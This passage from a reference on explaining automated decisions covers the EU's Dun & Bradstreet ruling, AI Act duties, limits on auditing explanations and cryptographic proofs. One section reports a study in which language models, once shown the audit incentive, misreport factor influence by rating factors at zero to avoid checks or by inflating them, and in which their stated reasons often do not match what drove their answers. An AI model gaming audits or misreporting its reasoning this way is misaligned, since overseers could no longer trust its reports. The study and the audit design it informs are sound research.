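A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found CK not creditworthy. CK wanted to know how D&B had reached that result, and the dispute went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is now the main ruling on what an organisation in the EU must explain about an automated decision.

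CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to such a decision can contest it and ask for a human to intervene, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explain Yourself* that the duty to provide this information falls on the organisation that decides how to use the data, even if another firm built the software. An employee's approval doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 unless the employee has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data.

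The Court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can itself be the decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. A scoring agency such as D&B can therefore owe an explanation for another company's refusal.

### What the Court required

D&B had given CK a score and told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score indicated very good credit standing, which made no sense alongside the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that D&B had not explained enough, but D&B supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what D&B should hand over:

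- the personal data behind each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value (for example, one value for everybody aged 30 to 39)
- a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the rest

The Court of Justice instead held that D&B must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because CK needs to understand the reasons to contest them. People must be able to tell which of their data the software used, and an organisation can't escape the duty to explain because its calculations are complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

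That suggestion describes something very close to a counterfactual explanation. If the credit-scoring network from the earlier example belonged to a European bank, the bank might write:

> We used your debts, your late payments and the 18 other facts listed below. We would have accepted you, even with your three late payments, if your debts had been about €6,800 or less instead of €20,000. We would still have refused you if your debts had been the same and you had no late payments.

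A US notice would also have to give the principal reasons. Publishing the network's weights would satisfy neither legal system.

The words "actually applied" matter most to an assessor because, like the US rules, they make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the phone company based its refusal on one profile and D&B explained another, D&B still owes an explanation of the first. A bank that takes its reasons from a LIME model, which only approximates the network, similarly risks giving reasons the network didn't use wherever the approximation is poor.

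The Austrian court also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. The Court replied that people have a right to check that their personal data are correct, but it did not give them a way to test whether the stated reasons were the real ones. CK could see that something was wrong only because the disclosed score contradicted the refusal. An applicant would find it much harder to detect a false explanation that fits the decision.

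### Trade secrets

D&B had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when this would expose a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant receives, but it should not refuse the applicant all information.

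This procedure also partly makes up for the applicant's inability to verify the reasons. An authority that has a scorecard's formula and the applicant's data can recalculate the score. For a neural network, the authority would need to run the exact version that made the decision, or supervise the company doing so. The GDPR lets authorities demand all the information they need for their tasks, but a company that kept no explanation records may be unable to comply.

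### Duties under the AI Act

The GDPR protects people whose data an organisation uses. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which prompted EASA's proposed rules, works more like a product safety law. Most of its duties apply to the provider, the firm that develops an AI system or has it developed, and some apply to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The duties below apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, recruitment software and many AI-based medical devices.

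| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Does the text require an explanation method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, technical documentation | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | A file on the system's design, data and tests | No |
| 12, logs | Provider, who builds the logging | Those who monitor the system | Automatic records of relevant events | No |
| 13, information | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | Disputed |
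| 14, human oversight | Provider | The deployer's staff | The means to interpret, override and stop the system | No, but available tools count |
| 86, explanation | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | No, only an explanation |

Article 11 requires the provider to complete the technical file before the system goes on the market. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the "relevance of the different parameters", and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the system's outputs. That assessment is the closest thing in the file to an explanation requirement and a natural place for an assessor to start. A provider could cover the general logic of the credit network with averaged Shapley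 values, or with a page of prose and a list of inputs, but Article 11 gives the refused applicant no right to see either.

The law that amended the AI Act this summer, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets small and some medium-sized firms use a simplified form for the technical file, which notified bodies must accept. It also requires a provider and its model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This agreement should help a firm that builds a credit product on another company's network, since the firm can't document details its supplier won't disclose.

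Article 12 sets few requirements for what a log must contain. The events have to be relevant to detecting risks and monitoring the system, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. A recruitment system could log the time and score of every application and omit the application itself. Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, whereas the provider has to keep the technical file for ten years. A rejected job applicant who complains after eight months might therefore find that the system is still fully documented but the record of the decision is gone. An explanation record has to contain more than Article 12 clearly requires and be kept for longer than the six-month minimum.

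Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A heat map is weak evidence that the provider has met its duty. In the trial with 457 hospital clinicians, heat maps did not reliably help them resist a biased model. An assessor should ask for a test in which the overseers see incorrect outputs.

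### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the current text of the right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements.

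Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 applies even if a human makes the decision. If a loan officer reads the network's risk estimate, studies the application for half an hour and turns it down, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions probably don't apply, but Article 86 does. Evans and colleagues add that an organisation can also be an affected person, so a small company refused a loan might have a claim.

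Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues in an opinion piece that the GDPR right will therefore limit Article 86's practical effect. That seems too pessimistic, because many organisations use AI to advise staff rather than to replace them.

The wording is a more serious limit. A bank could say that the estimate was one of three things the officer considered, and that the main elements of the decision were high debt and late payments. This explains the officer's decision and the part the estimate played in it, but not why the network estimated a risk of 0.60. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. On that view, the bank's answer is inadequate whenever the estimate weighed heavily in the decision,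 because the applicant can't challenge a number without knowing what produced it. The recitals, the explanatory statements at the start of the Act, support BEUC's view because they call for an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights.

### Who checks the provider

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out. This may be a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

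| System | Who checks it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring network | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face identification | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to check the system itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Chest X-ray classifier | Usually a notified body, under medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Pedestrian detector, landing system | Vehicle and aviation authorities, under their own laws | When those laws adopt the requirements |

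The provider of the credit network checks its own quality management system and technical file, and confirms that its development process matches the file. Nobody outside the firm has to look at the explanations before release. Authorities can inspect the system later, but this arrangement relies heavily on the provider's honesty and the bank's validators.

Where a notified body is involved, Annex VII gives it access in stages. It examines the technical file and, where relevant and necessary, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can access the trained model and its parameters only if every other reasonable means has failed. It must give reasons for requesting this access, and laws on trade secrets still apply.

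A notified body can do much of the work described in this reference with only the power to order tests. For example, it can check a heat map by ordering a test that blanks out the marked regions, without reading the model's weights. But recalculating the heat map with a gradient-based method such as Grad-CAM requires the model's internals, so a notified body that waits for the last stage may never get to repeat that step. It should ask the provider early on to run the calculation while the notified body's staff watch.

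These powers also apply to products such as medical devices. Notified bodies that already assess such products can check them against the AI Act if the bodies meet certain conditions, but the Omnibus requires these bodies to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must decide which of the Act's duties it can limit for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. Those duties could include the ones in Articles 11 to 14, so a manufacturer of X-ray classifiers can't yet be sure which of these articles will apply in full.

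### The new dates

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays to standards and national supervisory arrangements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), Parliament adopted the change on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July.

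A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply is also exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that installs its credit network in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Articles 11 to 14. The amended text does not specify whether retraining the network on new data would count as a significant design change.

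The better reading is that few people, if any, can rely on Article 86 yet, though the GDPR right is not delayed. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), written before the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The Omnibus postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read alone it already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole Act, except its list of banned practices, and every system in use today predates December 2027.

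### Harmonised standards

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then, one harmonised standard was available and the rest were still in development.

That standard is EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The presumption took effect on 14 October 2026 with a Commission decision, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A firm now has an agreed way to show that it manages its development properly, which is process evidence. The European Commission's *Standardisation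 request AI Act* also calls for standards on Articles 9 to 15, which include logs, transparency and human oversight. Until those appear, each provider must work out for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means, and makers of face identification software cannot use the self-assessment option.

### Must a black-box model be explainable?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act requires providers to make black-box models explainable. Those who think it does rely on the first sentence of Article 13. They argue that this sentence imposes a duty about design, so a provider can't meet it by attaching a longer manual to an opaque system. If the deployer can't interpret the output, the system doesn't comply, however accurate it is. A recital adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page also supports this reading, because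 one reason it gives for the law is that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision.

Their opponents point out that the same article later requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful high-risk systems have no such ability. They can add that interpreting an output is different from explaining it. A nurse can interpret a thermometer reading correctly without knowing how the thermometer works. By the same reasoning, a radiologist can interpret a pneumonia score of 0.8 if the provider states how often patients with that score have pneumonia and for which patients the figure is unreliable.

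Supporters of the stricter reading can correctly reply that "where applicable" limits only what goes into the instructions, not the design duty. But the word used in that duty is still "interpret", not "explain". Although the recital goes further than the article, it can't create a duty that the article lacks.

Evans and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that an organisation doesn't necessarily need a fully interpretable model, but it can't comply if it can't explain how it reached a decision or simply trusts a vendor's performance claims. They also hold that decisions with serious consequences need a high degree of interpretability. Their example is a hospital triage model that rated asthma patients at low risk from pneumonia. In the data, these patients had died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers noticed the mistake because the model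 consisted of readable rules.

Evans and colleagues conclude that an opaque model with the same fault could not comply. This goes too far, since a tester could add asthma to 1,000 patient records, rerun an opaque model and see the estimated risk fall. The example does show that readable rules have the advantage of revealing a fault nobody thought to test for.

On balance, the text requires that deployers can interpret a model's outputs well enough for their task, but lets the provider choose how to achieve this. A provider can therefore sell a black-box model that meets this requirement, and an assessor should test whether it does. For the X-ray classifier, reliable confidence figures and a list of the patient groups it handles badly may be enough. A bank needs more from its credit network because the GDPR obliges it to explain automated refusals.

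The bank can't count on Article 13 for the information it needs to explain a score to an applicant. The article ties the degree of transparency to the duties in one section of the Act, and neither the GDPR right nor Article 86 is in that section. A provider could argue that it must give the bank enough information to use the score properly, but not enough to explain it. The bank should therefore write its explanation requirements into the purchase contract, including the right to rerun old applications on the version of the network used to decide them.

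## Auditing explanations without full access to the model

A bank that buys a network can negotiate the right to rerun old applications on it, but a consumer group that collects refusal notices from thousands of borrowers has no such right. The group sees only decisions and explanations. The lender controls both the model and the software that explains it, so it can make the explanations misleading.

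Auditors without full access to the model can still compare its explanations with its decisions. For example, if a bank's notice says that it refuses almost everyone with three late payments and heavy debts, auditors can check whether almost all such applicants in the file were refused. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases this comparison needs and found that it is often far more than anyone could collect.

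### Measuring how well explanations fit

In this framework, a local explanation consists of a region *R* around the case and a simple classifier *g* that should give the same answers as the model *f* inside *R*. Suppose a lender writes, "We refuse applicants with at least three late payments and more than $15,000 of debt." Then *R* contains everybody who fits that description, and *g* always answers "refuse". Explanations of this form are called anchors. LIME and gradient methods also fit the framework because they approximate the model with a linear function near the case, although they rarely state how far the region extends.

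Four quantities describe the explanations. Here *x'* is a case drawn at random from the population, and *γ* is the highest error rate the assessor will tolerate.

```
local loss of x      =  Pr[ g(x') ≠ f(x'), given that x' is in R ]
explainability loss  =  share of cases x whose local loss is at least γ
local mass of x      =  Pr[ x' is in R ]
locality λ           =  the smallest local mass of any case
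```

If 2% of applicants fit the description in the notice, and the bank accepts one in ten of them, the explanation has a local mass of 0.02 and a local loss of 0.10. With *γ* at 0.15, the explanation passes. If 8% of applicants receive explanations that fail, the explainability loss is 0.08. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg count failures instead of averaging the local loss because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

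Local mass does not measure quality. A region that contains only the applicant has a local loss of zero but reveals nothing beyond the decision, while *g* could replace the model if the region contained everybody.

### How many cases the assessor needs

The assessor receives a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate the explainability loss. One method that works is to split the sample in two. For each explanation in the first part, the assessor finds the cases from the second part that fall inside its region and counts how many contradict it. The estimate is the share of explanations with too many contradictions. Leaving out logarithms, this method needs at most about this many cases:

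```
1/ε₂²  +  1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)
```

The two tolerances, *ε₁* and *ε₂*, set how precise the estimate has to be. Suppose *γ* is 0.10, *ε₁* is 0.5 and *ε₂* is 0.1. The estimate must then be no lower than the share of explanations with a local loss of at least 0.15, minus 0.1, and no higher than the share with a local loss of at least 0.05, plus 0.1. This requirement is quite loose, but to meet it 95% of the time, the method in the proof needs about 2,100 cases inside each region. If the smallest region holds 1% of the population, the assessor needs more than 210,000 cases in total. The constants in the proof are conservative, so fewer cases would probably be enough in practice, but the number required would still scale with 1/*λ*.

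A cleverer method can't remove it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every method there is some model, with some set of anchor explanations, on which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than:

```
c₀ / ( ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε) )
```

Here *ε* is the larger of the two tolerances, both of which must be below 1/48, and *c₀* and *c₁* are fixed constants. When *ε* is small, the number of cases required grows almost in proportion to 1/*λ*, so regions half the size require nearly twice as many.

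The difficult part of the proof is to rule out pooling. An assessor with only one or two cases in each region might hope to combine weak evidence from thousands of regions. A simplified example with two banks shows why this can fail:

- At bank A, half of the explanations have a local loss of 0.20 and the other half have none.
- At bank B, every explanation has a local loss of 0.10.

With *γ* at 0.15, half of bank A's explanations fail and none of bank B's do. But an assessor who sees only one case per region will find that 10% of cases contradict their explanations at both banks, however many regions the file covers. The assessor can distinguish the banks only when two cases fall in the same region. Both cases contradict the explanation 2% of the time at bank A (half of 0.20²) and 1% of the time at bank B (0.10²). The full proof uses more levels of local loss, chosen so that the two situations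 look identical until some region contains many more cases. The number of cases needed rises as the assessor demands more precision.

This is a worst-case result. For every method, there is some model whose explanations are hard to check, but this doesn't mean that every bank's explanations are. Still, an assessor who knows nothing about a bank's model can't rule out that it is one of these models.

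### How small the regions get

Suppose an application consists of 40 independent yes-or-no features, each with even odds, and an explanation fixes some of them. The assessor has 10,000 cases.

| Features fixed | Share of applicants in the region | Other cases expected in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

With 20 features fixed, about 99 in 100 explanations have no other case to compare them with. Getting 2,100 cases into one such region would take a dataset of about 2.2 billion cases. The lower bound applies only if the data include a continuous variable, such as a patient's weight, so yes-or-no features illustrate the arithmetic but not the theorem. Real features are also correlated, so a typical applicant usually shares a region with more cases than this calculation implies.

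Linear explanations can have even smaller regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion. They expect heat maps of photographs to have tiny regions as well, since the map for one picture is hardly ever valid for another, but they didn't measure this.

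Anchors can be checked on tables with few columns. A regulator could therefore require every explanation to state the region it applies to and to cover a minimum share of applicants, such as 1%. The provider would have to accept more exceptions within the wider regions, but the assessor could at least count them.

### Shapley values and other limits

The theorems do not cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a simple classifier. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), by Günther, Szabados and colleagues including Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, does cover them. It asks whether someone who already knows the decision on one case can use the explanation of that decision to rule out any pattern of decisions on a random sample of other cases.

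If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, exact Shapley values for one case give no information about how the model treats other cases. A deep enough tree can make a tiny exception for every case in the sample without changing the Shapley values for the case being explained. Pooling any finite number of explanations doesn't help. Shapley values are informative if the recipient knows that the tree has a limited depth. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for gradients, which give no information about other cases unless there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

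These results concern tabular data, and those for Shapley values concern trees, not neural networks. The definition is also strict, because it covers only what an explanation makes impossible, not what it makes unlikely. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can still help a developer look for faults. The lesson for an assessor is to ask for facts about the model alongside its explanations, such as a proven limit on how quickly its score can change. A counterfactual, for example, is much more informative if the provider can guarantee that no smaller change would reverse the decision. Ordinary search software finds a change that reverses the decision but can't guarantee that it is the smallest.

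An explanation must at least match the network's decisions, but it can match every decision it covers and still leave out the reason that matters. For example, "We refuse people in these three postcodes" may fit perfectly even though the network is responding to something else the residents have in common.

### Which reasons to check

An assessor who can rerun the model doesn't have to wait for cases to turn up in a region, but each rerun costs money. Checking only the factors that the explanation names as important would save money, but *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rewards leaving factors out of the explanation.

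In their set-up, a language model answers a question and then rates how much each part of the input influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. To check a rating, the assessor changes that part several times and reruns the model. The share of changes that alter the answer is the measured influence. The model loses points equal to the squared difference between its rating and the measurement, so its expected loss on one factor is:

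```
chance of a check × [ (p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n ]
```

Here *p* is the rating, *Δ* is the true influence and *n* is the number of changes. The last term is noise, which lowers the score even if the rating is exactly right.

Suppose a factor's true influence is 0.5 and the assessor makes three changes. An honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average each time the assessor checks it. If the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, a model that rates the factor at 0 is never checked and loses nothing. If the assessor instead checks every factor with a fixed chance of 40%, a rating of 0 no longer prevents a check, so it loses 0.133 points on average, while the honest rating loses 0.033.

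Rewarding the model for each important factor it reports encourages over-reporting, because naming factors that had no influence also increases the reward. Zhang and colleagues recommend using part of the budget for checks that do not depend on the report and the rest to check the factors rated highest.

They tried this with five commercial models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Measuring the influences took about 70,000 reruns. They then calculated what a perfectly calculating agent would report in each of the 4,000 resulting cases:

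| How the assessor chooses checks | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | Rates 36.9% of factors at zero to avoid checks |
| In proportion, with a bonus for reported factors | Inflates 63.1% of factors |
| Independently of the ratings | Reports every factor truthfully |
| 10% independently, the rest in proportion | Reports about 98% of factors truthfully |

The real models behaved like this agent when they saw the expected reward for each possible report, overwhelmingly rating everything at zero under the first rule and reporting truthfully under the third. When they saw only a description of the rule, they reported truthfully much less often. In repeated rounds with feedback, they drifted in the predicted direction. Current models therefore follow the incentive once somebody spells it out but don't reliably work it out for themselves. Staff at a company facing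 an inspection could work it out quite easily, so the result is at least as relevant to people as to models.

The 10% figure doesn't carry over to every audit. The paper's formula gives the smallest independent share at which telling the truth beats rating every factor at zero. For five factors, of which two have an influence of 0.5 and three have none, that share is 45% with three changes per factor and about 8% with thirty. A small share is enough when factors nearly always or never change the answer, because there is little noise. Otherwise the assessor needs more changes per factor or a larger share. The simplest safe rule is to choose all the tests before reading the explanations. The earlier test of the bank's refusal notices did something similar by also replacing factors that the notices had not named.

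### Whether models' stated reasons are the real ones

The same measurements show how well language models explain themselves when given no reason to hide anything. The score below is 1 minus the average squared difference between the model's ratings and the measured influences, so a perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark | What counts as a factor | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | A number in a maths problem | 0.965 |
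| HotpotQA | One of ten paragraphs of background text | 0.783 |
| BBQ | Part of a question about social stereotypes, such as the people's identity or behaviour | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA | One fact from the evidence supplied | 0.458 |

These scores look better than they are. A model that rated every factor at 0.5, whatever the question, would score at least 0.75, because no rating could be off by more than 0.5. On average, the five models scored below that on two of the four benchmarks and only slightly above it on a third. The high maths score is also less impressive than it seems. Changing any number in a problem usually changes the answer, so a model that rated every number as important would score well.

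The models' results on StrategyQA ranged from 0.306 for Qwen3.7-Max to 0.861 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro was no better than the others on BBQ, so an assessor can't assume that a model that gives reliable reasons on one task will do so on another. Zhang and colleagues also found that correct answers and faithful reasons were only weakly related.

One BBQ question describes a job interview in which Helen fails the maths part and John does very well, and asks who is good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered "John". It gave the candidates' behaviour a rating of 1.0 and their identity a rating of 0, but changing the identity altered the answer and changing the behaviour did not. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to what the answer depended on. This doesn't prove prejudice, because the edit may have swapped the two people's identities, which would also have changed the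 correct answer.

Some of the poor scores may come from how the researchers measured influence. They changed one factor at a time, so if either of two facts is enough for an answer, removing each in turn changes nothing and both appear to have no influence. A model that relied on both facts and cited both in its explanation would lose points. The measured influence of single factors also shifted noticeably when the researchers worded the changes differently, although the average scores hardly moved. An assessor should therefore agree on the exact changes in advance and be wary of conclusions about one factor in one case.

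Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies from 2023, by Turpin and others and by Lanham and others, as evidence that a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer. They also cite a 2026 paper by Mayne and others, which found that models' explanations of themselves help people predict the models' behaviour. These findings are compatible, since a stated reason can be useful on average and still be wrong in the case that someone is contesting. A developer that uses a language model in a regulated product shouldn't store the model's stated reasons as explanation records unless it has tested them by changing the inputs.

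### Proofs that keep the model secret

Providers often refuse access because the model is a trade secret. Cryptography offers a partial workaround. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets a customer check that a LIME explanation came from the provider's model without seeing the model.

The method uses two tools. A commitment is a short string calculated from the weights. It reveals nothing about them, but the provider can't later find different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a calculation on secret numbers is correct without revealing the numbers. For a loan application, the process is as follows:

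1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights. The network's architecture is public, and the bank either publishes its LIME settings or commits to them too.
2. The bank commits to a random number, and the applicant sends another with the application. The two together determine the altered copies that LIME uses, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
3. The bank runs the committed network on the application and the copies, and fits LIME's linear model.
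4. The bank sends the applicant the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out these steps correctly. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

Proofs of this kind are slow to produce, so Yadav and colleagues avoid repeating the fitting step inside the proof. Instead, the bank supplies a figure that no linear model could beat, and the proof shows that the bank's linear model comes close to it. This check takes much less computation than fitting the model again.

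For networks with two layers of 16 neurons and 14 to 23 inputs, using 300 altered copies, the bank's server took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof. The proof was about 13 kilobytes and took about 0.12 seconds to check. Rounding the weights to suit the cryptography reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. A variant called BorderLIME, which first finds a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the network there, took nearly five minutes.

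At 1.5 minutes each, 100,000 refusals would take 2,500 hours of server time, which a large lender could pay for. But these networks have fewer than 1,000 weights, while a chest X-ray classifier has millions. The experiments included no images, so they don't show that the method would be practical for such a classifier.

A valid proof shows that the bank used one fixed network for both the decision and the explanation, and that it ran LIME as promised. CK could not establish that much about D&B's credit score. Applicants still have to check that they all received the same commitment, so the bank should publish it.

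A correctly calculated LIME explanation can still be unfaithful, particularly if the bank committed to poor settings. The proof also doesn't show that the committed network is fair or that the bank built it honestly. Yadav and colleagues say that showing the latter requires a proof of training.

*ZKBoost* (2026) provides a proof of training for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The provider commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that training on that dataset produces that model. This rules out later tampering with the trained model. The proof does not show that the dataset was complete, accurate or representative, so somebody still has to inspect the data.

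### What each level of access allows

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an assessor with more access can audit explanations, but they don't specify what kind of access. The methods described so far suggest an answer.

| Access | Checks it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: recorded decisions and explanations | Looking for cases that contradict an explanation; checking that a stated reason is true of the applicant | Most explanations with small regions |
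| Unlimited queries | Replacing named factors; testing counterfactuals; blanking out image regions; running LIME independently | Heat maps that need gradients; proof that the queried model is the one in use |
| Weights | Recalculating Grad-CAM and integrated gradients; randomising weights; testing concepts; confirming the exact version | How common the cases in a region are; where the network picked up a cue |
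| Weights and training data | Recalculating Shapley values against a reference group from the data; searching the data for cues; retraining without them | Whether the data resemble the people the model will meet |

Outputs alone are better for refuting explanations than for confirming them. If the bank claims in a notice that it refuses everyone with a certain history, one accepted customer with that history disproves the claim. Finding no such customer proves little when the file contains hardly anyone with that history.

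Unlimited queries help the assessor most. In the example with 40 features, the assessor can fix the 20 that the explanation names, set the other 20 at random and run the model on 400 invented applicants. If the explanation is wrong for 10% of them, this measures the error rate to within about three percentage points, however few real applicants share those 20 values. The assessor should first rerun some recorded applications and compare the results with the original decisions, in case the provider has connected a different version of the model.

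If the assessor can make only a few queries, the provider can run most of the tests. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) presents methods for checking a provider's claims about statistics such as accuracy and fairness, and the simplest of them suits a pass-or-fail test of explanations. Suppose the assessor selects 10,000 refusal notices, and the bank reports for each one whether replacing the named factors reverses the refusal. If the bank claims that 90% pass but only 85% do, at least 500 of its answers are false. An assessor who reruns 90 notices, chosen at random after receiving the bank's answers, has a 99% chance of catching at least one false answer. Without the bank's answers, the assessor would need to test about 900 notices to tell 85% from 90% with similar confidence.

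The assessor still has to collect the full sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, no method of this kind can avoid this when the data come from the real world. If people judge the results, the difference under test must also be more than twice the average disagreement between the bank's judges and the assessor's. Otherwise an honest bank could fail just because its judges read some notices differently from the assessor's.

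Access to the weights adds little to an audit of the credit network, since its main explanations need only the model's outputs. It matters much more for the X-ray classifier, because a notified body can't recalculate the Grad-CAM maps without the weights.

Training data matter because an explanation's accuracy depends on the people it covers as well as on the model. Suppose the assessor knows that a model refuses everyone with more than $10,000 of debt, and the explanation given is "We refuse people who earn less than $30,000." If 90% of these low earners have that much debt, the explanation is right 90% of the time. In a town where only 20% do, it is right 20% of the time, even though the model's weights are the same.

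*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If there is no limit to the number of separate regions in which the model gives mixed answers, no fixed amount of data is enough to learn its average answer in each region, even for somebody who knows the model completely. Full access therefore doesn't entirely remove the problem of small regions. A training set of 10,000 applications would contain no more people who match on 20 features than the consumer group's file did. The assessor can invent as many matching applicants as the test requires, but has to judge which of them could plausibly exist.

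## A worked assessment: checking that explanation work was done

The assessment below is a constructed example. Its company, documents, dates and results are fictional, but the named studies are real.

An assessor visits the company that developed the pedestrian detector from the automotive example. The assessor can run the network, read the project's records and question the staff, so the problems of judging explanations from outputs alone don't arise. The company released version 4.3 of the network to a carmaker on 14 September 2026. The assessor picks one explanation requirement and follows it through the project:

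> XR-7. The team shall show that pedestrian detection does not depend on crosswalk markings. The test uses at least 1,000 pairs of images not used for training or tuning. The images in each pair differ only in whether the road has crosswalk markings. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two detection rates shall lie entirely between −2 and +2 percentage points.

The limit applies to the whole interval so that the team can't pass by testing only a handful of images, which would give a wide interval.

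### Following XR-7 through the records

XR-7 is in the requirements specification, which the safety manager signed on 2 March. The assessor looks for evidence that the requirement is linked to a hazard. XR-7 is linked to the car failing to brake for someone crossing where the paint has worn away. The team had reason to suspect that the stripes were helping the network detect people, since it missed 4% of people on zebra crossings and 5.2% of people elsewhere. The assessor asks the safety manager what could happen on the road if the detector failed this requirement, because someone who had copied XR-7 from another project would struggle to answer.

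A real project shows how such a dependence could arise. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) simplifies its example by assuming that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. A team that gathered images on that assumption would have hardly any that show people crossing elsewhere. The researchers warn that models can rely too heavily on features that vary too little in the data.

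The next document is the method selection note of 9 March. The team chose the patch-covering method from the dog-and-wolf example, with road texture as the cover. Each map yields a "markings share", the percentage of the total fall in the "pedestrian" score that comes from covering patches on the markings. The team rejected Grad-CAM because a distant pedestrian and the stripes underneath could fall in the same cell of its coarse grid. A comparison of both methods on the same images is good evidence for such a choice, but a remark that a method is widely used is not. The assessor asks the engineer what the rejected method got wrong.

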